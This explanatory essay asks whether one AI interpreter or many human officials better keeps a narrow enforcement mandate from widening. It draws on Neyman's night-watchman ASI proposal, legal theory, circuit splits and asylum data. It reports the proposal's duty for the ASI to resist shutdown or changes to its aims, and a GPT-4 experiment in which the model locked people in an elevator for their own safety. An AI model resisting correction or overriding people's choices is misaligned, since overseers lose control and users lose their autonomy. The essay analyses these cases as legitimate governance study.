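# One AI Interpreter or Many Human Officials: Which Keeps a Narrow Mandate Narrow?

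## What is being compared, and why does it matter who reads the mandate?

Police forces, regulators, courts and peacekeeping missions all act under a mandate, a written statement of what an enforcer may and must do. Every mandate is vague in places, so somebody has to decide which borderline cases it covers. Most legal systems leave that decision to many officials and judges, who sometimes disagree. A single AI system could instead decide every case and apply the same reading everywhere. A narrow mandate can broaden under either arrangement, and there are serious arguments on both sides about which better prevents this.

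The single-reader arrangement has a concrete proposal behind it. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, suggested that a leading power, or a coalition of them, build an artificial superintelligence (ASI, an AI system far more capable than people) with the narrow job of maintaining world peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised: a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and keeps its own monopoly on force. Neyman, who works on AI alignment, assumes that engineers have by then learned to build AI systems they can trust, and pictures the night watchman as the possible centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. It would have these duties:

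- prevent large-scale aggression, such as invasions, and catastrophes such as genocide or the release of a virus by terrorists, while leaving one-off murders to national police;
- watch the world closely enough to do this, with as little intrusion as possible;
- stop or audit the building of rival superintelligences, while improving itself so that the ceiling on other AI systems can rise;
- resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its founders agreed in advance;
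- block premature claims to outer space;
- prevent other kinds of lock-in, meaning the permanent fixing of a set of values or a system of government;
- prevent underhanded tactics in negotiations between states.

Each duty has clear cases. If Russia prepares to invade Poland, the night watchman warns Russia that it will fail and, if Russia continues, destroys the weapons without injuring anyone. A reader who replied to the post raised a less clear case, in which China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. This is not "aggression" if the word covers only invasion by troops, but if it covers any use of force by a state on territory it does not control, the night watchman should step in. Neyman accepts that the founders might have to write in an exception for Taiwan to win China's consent. That exception would settle the question for Taiwan but leave it open for every other disputed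 territory.

"Lock-in" is even harder to interpret. It plainly covers a police state that AI systems keep in power forever, but a broad reading might also cover the principles in Germany's constitution that no later parliament may amend away. It might even cover the night watchman, since Neyman would let only a consensus of the major powers amend its duties. Neyman's example of an "underhanded" tactic is extortion, in which the United States tells Muslim countries to sign a deal or it will publish drawings of Muhammad. Another reader objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does. If a threat to cut aid or raise a tariff counts as underhanded, the enforcer of a narrow mandate supervises ordinary diplomacy.

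Here, an expansive reading is one that applies a term to more cases than earlier practice did, whether or not the reading is correct. A newly built enforcer has no earlier practice, so its readings have to be compared with what the founders expected when they signed, and the founders may not all have expected the same thing.

### Why better drafting does not remove the problem

Writing the mandate more carefully helps only up to a point, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of why. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. Cars and buses are plainly vehicles. For bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car, there are reasons for and against using the word, and no settled convention decides between them. Hart called this the open texture of rules. Whoever applies the rule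 in such a case has to choose, by asking whether the case resembles the plain ones closely enough in relevant respects.

Hart argued that drafters cannot make these choices ahead of time because they do not know every combination of facts that the future will bring and, partly for that reason, their aims are unsettled. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet mattered more than cars in the park, but nobody had thought of toy cars, so they had never decided whether quiet mattered more than a child's pleasure in one. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but do not end it, because they also use general words. Neyman's suggestion that the night watchman could settle ambiguities by working out a "fair bargain" between the powers has this weakness, because "fair" is at least as vague as "aggression".

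Hart attributed the difficulty to our being "men, not gods", but a superintelligence would not fully escape it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, applies Hart's two handicaps to AI systems, which he sees as already acting much like judges when they interpret language and choose between courses of action. A far more capable system would certainly know more of the facts, and could list thousands of borderline cases before anyone signed the treaty. The founders would still have to say what they wanted in each case. Where they had no settled view, or held opposed ones, the system could not work out what they wanted from a better forecast and would have to choose for them.

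Diplomats have already tried to define "aggression", one of the night watchman's central terms. The Soviet Union put a definition to the UN General Assembly in 1950. Wilmshurst recounts in *Definition of Aggression* that the International Law Commission and then three special committees failed to agree on one, before a fourth committee produced the text that the Assembly adopted in December 1974. Cold War tension explains part of the delay, but some governments also feared that any list of aggressive acts would be incomplete and so misleading. States also raised borderline cases. Landlocked states wanted "blockade" to include cutting off their access to the sea, and coastal states worried that protecting their fish stocks might count as an attack on another country's fleet. The finished text lists examples, adds that the list is not exhaustive, and allows the Security Council to find no aggression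 where an act lacks "sufficient gravity". The Council therefore still had to judge each case, and it has hardly ever used the definition.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that even the plain cases depend on more than words. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked whether the park rule excludes a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller largely accepted the idea of borderline cases but denied that language alone settles the clear ones, and he held that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose.

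Reading a rule for its purpose can narrow or broaden its terms. It narrows "vehicle" when it lets the truck in. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations and two men arrested under it. One was a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a late train. The other had a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller suggested that a judge might reasonably free the first and fine the second, which would stretch "sleep" to cover someone who is awake. "Keeping the peace" is a much broader purpose than clearing station benches, so an interpreter who reasons from it can justify a great deal.

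*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a dialogue in which GPT-4 did something similar. The researchers told the model to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown against a deadly virus asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in to keep them safe.

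### Mission creep, noise, drift and jumps

Mission creep is the gradual growth of an institution's activities beyond what its mandate was meant to cover, and it can happen without any change to the mandate's text. Sinclair's *To Reform the World* traces how international organisations widened their powers over the past century without formally amending their founding treaties. His example in Victoria University of Wellington's *nation building and the making of modern states* (2017) is armed peacekeeping, which the United Nations took up in the 1950s although its Charter does not mention it. Many people think the UN was right to do so, which is a good reason to use the word "expansive" neutrally. Sinclair (2024) observes that such growth often follows a major outside event, so it can be less gradual than "creep" implies.

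A made-up scale helps separate three patterns that people tend to confuse. Suppose every incident between states has a seriousness score from 0 to 100, and an official calls an incident aggression if its score passes some threshold.

Noise is variation between decision-makers on similar cases that has no consistent direction. If ten officials have thresholds scattered between 50 and 70, and the average stays at 60 from year to year, a state's treatment depends on which official it gets, but the mandate as a whole is not growing. Noise is usually contrasted with bias, in the statistical sense of a consistent error in one direction. The review *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* points out that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "bias" in this sense in their book on noise.

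Drift is a change over time in the average reading. The ten officials lower their thresholds by about a point a year because each treats the last few cases as normal. After fifteen years, the average threshold is 45.

In a jump, the threshold falls from 60 to 45 in one step. If one official out of ten does this, the average threshold falls by 1.5 points, and the other nine still decide similar cases the old way. If a single interpreter does it, the threshold falls by the full 15 points on the day of the decision. It ends up where the drift would have taken it, but nobody has had fifteen years to notice and object. Much depends on detection time, which is how long it takes, after a mistaken reading is adopted, for someone able to change it to recognise the mistake.

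### How dispersed interpreters work: the US federal courts

The U.S. federal courts are a well-documented example of dispersed interpreters, meaning many officials or courts that apply the same term and can read it differently. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Introduction To The Federal Court System* describes three levels. Cases start in one of 94 district courts, which hold trials. A party that loses can appeal to one of 13 courts of appeals. Twelve of these each cover a region, known as a circuit, and the thirteenth handles patents and some other subjects for the whole country. The Supreme Court is at the top and mostly chooses its own cases.

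Three judges usually hear an appeal. Their published decision binds every district court in the circuit and later panels of the same appeals court until the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule. It does not bind other circuits, so a federal statute can mean one thing in Boston and another in San Francisco. Lawyers call it a circuit split when two or more appeals courts reach different conclusions on the same question of federal law. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The U.S. Court of Appeals*, counts nearly a hundred splits that opened or widened in 2025 and were still unresolved the following July. A split is one of the main reasons for the Supreme Court to take a case, but the Court takes few cases. It decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 term, while the twelve regional appeals courts published 3,420 precedential opinions in fiscal year 2025.

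Two features of this system complicate a simple contrast between one reader and many. First, the 94 district courts provide fewer than 94 independent readings, because all the trial judges in a circuit follow the same appeals court. Independence matters here, meaning the degree to which interpreters reach their readings without copying one another or obeying a common superior. On a question that the appeals courts have already decided, there are at most about a dozen independent readings. Second, the Supreme Court is a single interpreter for the entire country. Unlike a lone AI system, it can wait while several lower courts work on a question first, a practice known as percolation.

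### Two claims about a single interpreter

The case for one AI interpreter starts from the differences among human officials. In a large group, a few will be zealous, careless or ambitious, and will stretch a term further than their colleagues would. Giving every case to one system takes the decisions away from those officials. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, makes a similar argument about government agencies. He argues that algorithms remove noise and can also reduce bias because they take no mental shortcuts, though they can pick up discrimination from their data. The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) gives his practical test, which is to use algorithms where people are more likely to err than the machine is.

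On the opposing view, a single AI interpreter does eliminate the officials who stray, but if it stretches a term, the stretch applies immediately and to everybody. No second office decides like cases differently, so nobody can point to a conflict as a sign that the reading is in doubt. According to He and colleagues, courts also have appellate review to police how judges interpret, while the methods for training AI systems on written principles have nothing comparable.

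Rough arithmetic shows how both claims can hold. Suppose each interpreter has a 5 per cent chance of adopting an unduly broad reading, and twenty officials split the caseload equally and decide independently. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is about 64 per cent, but each error affects only a twentieth of the cases, and a majority is extremely unlikely to go wrong together. A single system with the same 5 per cent chance of error would apply the broad reading to every case if it went wrong. On average, 5 per cent of cases fall under the broad reading either way. A person therefore needs a further reason to prefer one arrangement, such as that the machine errs less often than the typical official, that officials copy one another's mistakes, or that somebody corrects one kind of error sooner than the other.

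Both sides say that a single interpreter would be "uniform", but they can mean different things by it. They may mean only that everyone works from the same text. American appeals courts already do, and they still disagree about what it means. They may mean that the same system reads the text in every case, which does not guarantee the same outcome in like cases. Under a rule to "minimize harm", as He and colleagues point out, one model might count only physical harm on one occasion and emotional or reputational harm on the next. Or they may mean that like cases get like outcomes. Most people affected by a rule want this, and human courts can achieve it too, slowly, by following precedent.

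The fourth meaning is a common route for correction. Even when lower courts disagree, litigants in every circuit can ask the same Supreme Court to overturn a reading, though it turns most of them away. An AI enforcer could have one text and one system and treat like cases alike, yet a state that thinks "aggression" has been misread could still have nowhere to take its complaint. Neyman also suggests a possible version with two enforcers, in which a Chinese night watchman oversees the United States and its allies and an American one oversees everyone else. He leaves open who would decide if the American system moved to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system moved to stop the American system.

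## Does removing idiosyncratic officials stop a term from widening?

American asylum decisions show how far officials can differ when they apply the same words to similar people. An applicant must show past persecution or a well-founded fear of it, and both phrases leave many borderline cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another. Differences between applicants probably explain little of that gap, because administrators assign cases to even out workloads, without regard to the merits.

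The gaps between judges have lasted. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research group that compiles court records, reports that individual San Francisco judges' grant rates, measured over about six years, ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 per cent. Part of that range may come from differences in caseload, because some judges hear more detained applicants or more people without lawyers.

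*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) examines sentences for an identical case, so differences between cases can't explain the variation. In a Polish exam that affected their careers, 232 judicial candidates each had six and a half hours to sentence the same defendant from the same court file of more than 100 pages. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 per cent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 per cent community service, 9 per cent immediate prison and 5 per cent a fine. Prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. The candidates were beginners, and choosing a sentence allows more discretion than deciding whether a word applies, so the figures may overstate how much experienced officials differ over a term. Uhl also notes that a judge can be the harshest in a district without knowing it, since each assumes that the others do much the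 same.

A single system could stop outcomes from depending on which official decides a case, but it would not do so by removing a fixed set of outliers, because an official can be ordinary on most questions and an outlier on one. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a study of judicial panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States, where several judges decide the same case. Judges who were stricter overall were often more lenient than their colleagues in a particular case. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found something similar in one regional asylum office. Only one officer in eleven strayed far from the office's average across all the main nationalities, but fifteen of 39 did for Indian applicants, with grant rates from 3 to 88 per cent. The officers may have disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or how much fraud.

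### Why variation is not creep

Random variation between officials is unfair to individual applicants, but errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the average reading of a term stays the same. The term widens only if the errors tend towards broader readings or some process selects the broad ones.

Variation among officials can shrink while drift grows, as happened with federal judges in Oklahoma City. Federal sentencing guidelines were binding until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) later studied judges in 30 cities. It measured each judge's sentences relative to the guideline minimum and compared them with the city average. Between the first years after the ruling and the period that ended in 2017, the average gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judge grew from 18.2 to 27.6 percentage points.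 In Oklahoma City, however, the gap shrank from 32.1 points to 6.9. Over the same years, as Law360 noticed, the average sentence there moved from 1 per cent below the guideline minimum to more than 19 per cent below it. An overseer who watched only for disagreement among the judges would have missed this shift, which many people welcome because they think the guidelines were too severe.

Asylum decisions have drifted too, and much further. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) puts the national grant rate at over 50 per cent early in President Biden's term, 32 per cent at its end and 5.5 per cent in June 2026. A lower grant rate narrows "refugee" but widens the class of people whom the government may deport, so it works as an expansive reading for an agency with a mandate to deport. New personnel explain only part of the fall. In two fiscal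 years, 279 immigration judges, about 38 per cent of the bench, were fired or resigned. But of 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the start, and the rise averaged 33 percentage points. Changes in policy and in the mix of applicants also affect these rates, so the figures do not isolate a change in how judges read the law. Still, the average can move a long way while large differences between judges persist.

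### The ratchet

When officials read a term differently, it widens if they copy the broadest reading and treat it as the new baseline. The term can ratchet wider this way even if no official is a zealot. A ministry that wants more power can take its request to the most willing official and then cite the approval to everyone else. The people who would benefit from the narrowest reading may not know it exists.

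Suppose twelve officials independently choose the seriousness score above which an incident counts as aggression, and their thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The lowest threshold, which gives the broadest reading, will on average be about 52, or 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. If all twelve then adopt 52 as the baseline and set new thresholds around it with the same spread, the lowest will be near 44. With 100 officials, the first round alone would lower the threshold by about 2.5 standard deviations, to 47.

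| Independent readings | Shift per round, in standard deviations | Threshold after one round | Threshold after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 57 | 52 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 52 | 36 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 47 | 22 |

If the twelve officials adopt the average of their readings instead, the expected shift is zero. The baseline still moves by about 1.4 points a round, but it rises as often as it falls. The expected shift is also zero if officials copy the narrowest reading as often as the broadest. Variation among officials therefore tends to widen the term only when they copy broad readings more often than narrow ones.

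Copying the broadest reading widens a term less when officials think alike, but such officials are also less likely to disagree when they are all wrong. Suppose three-quarters of the variance in their readings comes from something they share, such as the same training. The remaining quarter, which accounts for all the differences between them, has half the standard deviation of the full readings, so copying the broadest reading moves the baseline by 0.8 standard deviations instead of 1.6.

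A single interpreter has no colleagues to copy, which helps only if it does not widen the term by building on its own past decisions. A system that reads a term afresh in each case may read it slightly differently each time, and if it treats past decisions as precedent, it can choose among those readings. If it takes the broadest of its last twelve decisions as the baseline, the term widens by the same 1.6 standard deviations as it would with twelve officials, and a machine could get through the rounds much faster. The founders could try to prevent this by requiring it to compare every new case with a fixed set of examples that they approved, and never with its own latest decision. Human institutions have other checks, such as a conflict between courts, which can stop the widening if a higher court then picks the narrower reading.

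### Fear of blame

Officials need a reason to favour the broad reading, and that reason is often fear of blame. American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that approve research on people before it starts. Federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". That phrase plainly covers a drug trial, but it is unclear whether it covers an anthropologist's interviews. *Regulating Creativity* describes how review spread from medicine into a wide range of social science and, in some cases, the humanities. In a 2005 white paper, C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues at the University of Illinois called this mission creep and attributed it to several causes, including unclear definitions and excessive precautions against lawsuits and shutdowns.

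The fear had some basis. In 2001 the federal government suspended nearly all the human research it funded at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. In Relias Media's *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review*, Joan Sieber, who studies research ethics, observes that if a university got into trouble, the first person to lose a job would be the untenured IRB administrator. Wrongly approving a dangerous study may lead to a death and a shutdown, which is far worse for a board than annoying a historian by insisting on reviewing harmless interviews. Every board therefore has the same reason to lean towards more review, so their errors accumulate instead of cancelling out.

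An official who understands a rule perfectly well may still stretch it, because missing a real case can be worse for them than raising a false alarm. Suppose the official expects to suffer a loss *m* for a miss and a loss *f* for a false alarm. Acting minimises the expected loss whenever the chance that the case is real exceeds *f*/(*f* + *m*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

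Giving the decision to one reader does not change that calculation. The recent history of IRBs offers a partial test. When each hospital in a trial had its own board, the boards could reach contradictory decisions about the same study, as *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* recounts. If every hospital had to follow the same protocol, the investigators presumably had to satisfy the most demanding board, so each added hospital could make the requirements stricter but not looser. A revised federal rule now requires a single board for most federally funded research at several sites. It took effect in January 2020, when there was little data on its benefits, according to *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate*.

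*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* reports that many of the expected benefits have so far not appeared, and that many investigators and research offices think the change has shifted their work or even added to it. The rule also introduced a vague phrase by requiring the single board to consider "local context", and *Local context review by single institutional review boards* finds that nobody has settled what that includes. This evidence concerns burden and delay, so it cannot show whether a single board reads "research" more narrowly. The reform also did not create one reader for the country, since different studies can still go to different boards. The clearest narrowing came from redrafting, because the same revision declared that oral history, journalism and biography are not "research" under the rule.

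Giving all the decisions to one board may even increase the fear. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* cites Jerry Menikoff's 2010 argument that when many boards review one study, responsibility spreads so thinly that participants may face undue risks. If Menikoff is right, a single board should be more careful, because it has nobody else to blame. That extra care could help patients in a risky trial but hurt the anthropologist.

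An AI interpreter has no career to lose, but the people who train it and answer for it do. They would hear about every invasion that the night watchman failed to stop. A needless audit of a laboratory would attract much less attention, particularly if its results were secret. If they penalised missed cases heavily in training and false alarms lightly, they would build the frightened administrator's threshold into the system. They could also publish the two penalties they chose, whereas the private worries of several thousand administrators are harder to set deliberately or disclose.

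### A category that grows as its cases become rare

People can widen a category even when they have nothing to fear. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed volunteers hundreds of dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some volunteers, the researchers gradually reduced the share of blue dots from half to about 6 per cent. Those volunteers began to count as blue some dots they had earlier called purple. The shift occurred even when the researchers warned volunteers that blue dots would become rarer, or asked and paid them to stay consistent. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, the category shrank.

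Levari and colleagues got the same result with more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, volunteers began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the experiment closest to a mandate, volunteers decided whether proposed studies were ethical, as a review board does. As the researchers supplied fewer unethical proposals, the volunteers began to reject ambiguous ones that they would earlier have approved. These were short tasks with low stakes and no written precedents, and a judge who can look up last year's decisions may be more consistent. But an enforcer that succeeds makes violations rarer, and the volunteers widened their definitions as the cases they were looking for became rarer. If the night watchman made invasions very rare, the most serious incident of the year might be a fishing dispute, and it might start to look like aggression.

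Having many officials does not remove this effect. The volunteers each judged alone and typically shifted in the same direction, so averaging their answers would preserve the shift. More officials help only if they see different caseloads. An official in a region with frequent armed clashes would keep an older, narrower standard, and a colleague in a quiet region might notice the difference. A single interpreter sees one worldwide caseload, so it has no other official's standard to compare with its own.

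An AI interpreter that judged each case against fixed examples would have no memory of recent cases to distort its standard, while one that kept learning from its caseload could drift as the volunteers did. Only experiments on AI systems can show how often such drift happens.

### Does burdening everyone alike restrain the enforcer?

If an enforcer treats everyone alike, the people it burdens might also restrain it politically. In 1940, as attorney general, Robert Jackson told Congress that a judgment should not depend on the personality of whichever judge happens to get the case, a remark that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues use to open their paper. In 1949, as a Supreme Court justice, he gave a different reason for treating people alike.

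The case, *Railway Express Agency v. New York*, concerned a city ban on vehicle advertising that let businesses advertise themselves on their own delivery vans. Railway Express, which sold space on the sides of its trucks, complained of unequal treatment. Jackson agreed with the other justices that the city should win, because selling space differs from advertising one's own business. But he warned that the surest way to invite arbitrary government is to let officials "pick and choose" whom a rule will burden, since they then escape the "political retribution" that a general burden would bring.

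Jackson's argument is a stronger case for a single interpreter than the complaint about lotteries, because it gives a reason equal treatment could keep a term narrow. A hundred officials can each stretch a term against a few unpopular people without provoking wide opposition, but a system that applies one broad reading to everyone antagonises everyone at once. If the night watchman treated threatening a tariff as an "underhanded" tactic, the United States, China and the European Union would all object at the same time.

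Uniform interpretation stops a term from widening only if the burden falls on people who can retaliate, and a uniform reading can still burden only a few. If "blockade" includes denying a landlocked neighbour access to the sea, the rule applies to every state but burdens only those with landlocked neighbours. The exception for Taiwan that Neyman would concede to win China's consent resembles New York's exemption for delivery vans, because it spares one of the parties best able to resist a broad reading. Weaker states would then have to resist a broad reading of "aggression" without China's help.

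The objectors also need a way to make the enforcer back down. New York's shopkeepers could vote out the council, but only a consensus of the major powers could amend the night watchman's duties. A reading of those duties that hurt every major power might produce that consensus. If it hurt all but one, the remaining power could veto the correction.

### Officials who refuse

The independence that lets officials stretch a term also lets them refuse to. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the US Justice Department, bases a warning on this point in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). He observes that presidents have never really controlled the millions of people who work for them. Civil servants deliberately delay orders, misread guidance, resist quietly, or never learn what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would give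 orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened.

Rozenshtein thinks AI could end this. Engineers could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts, and agencies could route every memo and recommendation through it. A few decisions would occasionally go back to the president to check that the model had not drifted. The president would in effect have an opinion on every wetlands permit. Rozenshtein suggests that bureaucratic friction may be "a feature, not a bug", though lawyers who favour a "unitary executive", meaning full presidential control of the executive branch, regard it as a fault.

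Rozenshtein also answers Jackson in his lecture. He imagines a single system that finds every visitor who has overstayed a visa and issues an order against each one. It would treat them all equally, but they cannot vote, so the political retribution Jackson describes would have to come from their relatives, employers and neighbours. Rozenshtein adds that Congress set harsh penalties in many laws on the assumption that officials would ignore minor breaches. Full enforcement would then make the law harsher than Congress intended, even if no one changed how they interpreted it.

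In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith asks why it would be dictatorship for an AI system to obey both the president and the law, when voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein answers that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the system would obey the law, and that people should ask how they would feel if the other party held the same power. Goldsmith also values what officials learn when agencies argue with one another, and doubts that the government is competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein largely concedes the last point for the most sweeping version, but thinks it would be easy to build a narrower one that scores every asylum application, which a president could tune to reject or accept everyone.

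Another critic, DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects more change from information flowing up to one model that advises the president than from the president's preferences flowing down to every desk. In that case, human officials could still carry out the orders, and some of the friction would remain.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains why human subordinates sometimes refuse orders. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president may prosecute those who do break it, and people bring their own moral commitments to work. They also leak, which is how the public learned of the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison. AI systems have none of these motives by default, although designers might build in a duty to report abuses to Congress. O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle when this kind of friction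 is essential to liberty and when it is only waste.

The immigration courts show how much protection human friction gives when a superior can dismiss the officials. Immigration judges work for the attorney general and lack the life tenure of federal judges. The administration has removed judges with high grant rates, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*. More than two dozen judges told The New York Times (2026) that they felt steady pressure to deport people or risk their jobs. Wallace (2026) writes in *Immigration Courts Were Never Independent. Why The President Is Testing The Limits* that many of those who stayed gave in. The pressure cannot account for the whole decline in grant rates, because TRAC's figures show that they were already falling steadily under Biden. Still, the rate took about seventeen months to fall from 32 per cent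 to 5.5 per cent, and about a quarter of the long-serving judges had not raised their denial rates. Rozenshtein's asylum model could have made the whole change overnight. The delay gave lawyers and reporters time to document the change, but it did not save most of the applicants.

Officials' resistance to change also protects broad readings already in place, because an official who ignores an order to widen a term may be just as slow to obey a later order to narrow it. From 2006, federal officials encouraged universities to let one board review each multisite trial, partly to cut needless review, but local boards still differed in how willing they were to defer to another board.

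## How do conflicting rulings bring a disputed reading up for correction?

An official who quietly ignores a new reading can slow its adoption, but this doesn't make anyone decide whether the reading is right. Conflicting court rulings can force that decision. *Following Lower-Court Precedent* (Bruhl, 2014) gives an example similar to Hart's ban on vehicles in a park, in which a federal statute bars "vehicles" from wildlife refuges and appeals courts disagree about whether a skateboard is a vehicle.

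Suppose the first appeals court to face the question adopts the expansive reading. Its ruling binds only one of the twelve regions, so if the reading is wrong, the mistake affects only that region for now.

A second court then hears the same argument from the government, reads the first opinion and disagrees. The conflict is a sign that one reading may be wrong, because judges with similar training have reached opposite results from the same text. Appeals judges normally explain their published decisions, so the second ruling also gives anyone who opposes the broad reading a detailed argument for the narrow one.

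Litigants make the conflict known. A skateboarder fined in the first region will cite the second court's opinion, and so will lawyers in regions where no court has ruled. Meanwhile, both rules are in force, so people can compare their consequences, such as whether more nests are disturbed in refuges that allow skateboards.

Eventually a losing party asks the Supreme Court to step in. Bruhl says conflict between lower courts is probably the most important factor in the Court's choice of cases, and that the Court usually declines cases without it. *Overvaluing Uniformity* (Frost, 2008) reports that about 70 per cent of the cases the Court hears in full involve questions that have divided lower courts. The reading the justices choose then binds the whole country.

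When the Supreme Court resolves a split between lower courts, it may choose the broad reading. The justices can learn from a split that a reading is in doubt, but not which side is mistaken. In Bruhl's example, six appeals courts call skateboards vehicles and one disagrees. Bruhl studied the Court's decisions from October 2010 to June 2013 and found that it usually sided with the majority of lower courts, though it quite often rejected a view that nearly all of them held.

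When appeals courts disagree about a law, whether somebody goes to prison can depend on which court hears the case. *Twelve Sisters* (Shauku, 2018) repeats an example from the political scientist Sidney Ulmer. One appeals court held that a person was guilty of threatening the president only if they intended to carry out the threat, and another held that they need not intend it. Shauku also points out that many litigants never ask the Supreme Court for review, because it costs a lot and usually fails. The justices may therefore never hear of some conflicts.

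### What does the Supreme Court gain by waiting?

Defenders of percolation usually claim that it does more than alert the Supreme Court to a disputed reading. They think the Court decides better after waiting, so it should sometimes turn a case away. Coenen and Davis (2021) show in *Percolation's Value* that this idea is fairly new. Until the 1950s, legal treatises told lawyers to expect the Court to take any clear conflict between two appeals courts. The justices first debated "percolation" by name in their opinions in 1985.

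Coenen and Davis ask whether the Court gains anything by waiting if it will decide the issue anyway. They first consider five kinds of information that lower courts might provide.

Lower-court judges can suggest arguments and ways of framing a problem, which Coenen and Davis call crowdsourcing. But the justices get plenty of suggestions once they take a case, since outside groups file briefs in about 98 per cent of cases, roughly 800 briefs a year. Lower-court judges have something special to add mainly when the question is about how courts should run.

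The justices also see a wider range of facts in a series of cases than in one. A judge who has seen only the case of a skateboarder racing through a colony of nesting birds might write a rule that makes no sense for a child rolling across the car park. Coenen and Davis accept this, but note that the justices benefit only if they read the earlier cases. The justices could also learn about other situations from outside briefs, or avoid the problem by ruling narrowly.

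Different rules in different regions can work as an experiment. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), most justices declined to make trial judges screen all eyewitness identifications obtained in suggestive circumstances, partly because they feared it would burden the courts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that four appeals courts already required screening and had seen no flood of claims. As Coenen and Davis observe, her only evidence was the four rulings that had adopted the rule. Better data would often be hard to interpret, because regions differ in many ways besides the rule, and justices who care only about a statute's text might ignore the data.

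Lower-court rulings might also show how the public will react, but the public rarely notices obscure cases, and pollsters already ask about the famous ones. Finally, the number of courts that reached each result may indicate which answer is right, though Coenen and Davis reply that briefs from groups the justices trust can provide a similar signal.

Coenen and Davis also examine four ways in which percolation might help the court system as a whole. It might encourage the justices to engage with lower-court opinions, but they often don't. The justices expressly acknowledged a circuit split in only 17 of 138 Fourth Amendment decisions from the 1981 to 2010 terms. Percolation might also keep lower-court judges in practice on hard questions, but the Supreme Court takes so few cases that lower courts have plenty left. It might give the justices a reason to stay out of matters they should leave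 alone, though Coenen and Davis would rather they did so openly. Lastly, agreement among lower courts might make a controversial decision easier for the public to accept, if the public notices it.

Waiting also hurts people. William Rehnquist, then an associate justice, wrote in 1986 that a litigant who lost years ago takes little comfort in learning that the case helped the Court reach the right answer later. In a death penalty case, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that prisoners could be executed before the Court vindicated their rights. Coenen and Davis conclude that the benefits of percolation outweigh its drawbacks only in limited circumstances.

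Coenen and Davis think conflicting rulings probably do help the Court see which cases deserve its attention. They largely leave this benefit out of their criticism because their question is about what happens after the Court has decided to act. But it is the most important benefit for catching a mandate that is growing. Outside briefs can replace lower-court opinions only once a case is before the justices, and somebody has to notice the dispute first. Coenen and Davis also tentatively suggest that the justices could ask lower courts for their views on a pending case. That would collect competing arguments without years of extra litigation, but only on questions the justices had already picked out.

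### How often does anyone answer the alarm?

In *Legal Uniformity in American Courts*, Beim and Rader (2019) collected circuit splits that arose between 2005 and 2013 and identified every court and case involved in each. The Supreme Court resolved one-third of them, all within three years of the split's appearance, and was more likely to act when the disagreement was recent and growing. The other two-thirds persisted, kept producing lawsuits, and became no more likely to be resolved as they aged.

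Shauku studied 151 splits in four areas of law that appeals courts were still discussing between 1998 and 2010, and counted how many were over by the end of 2015.

| Area of law | Splits | Ended by the Supreme Court | Ended by the appeals courts | Ended by Congress | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and seizure | 27 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Employment discrimination | 64 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 43 |
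| Labour law | 39 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
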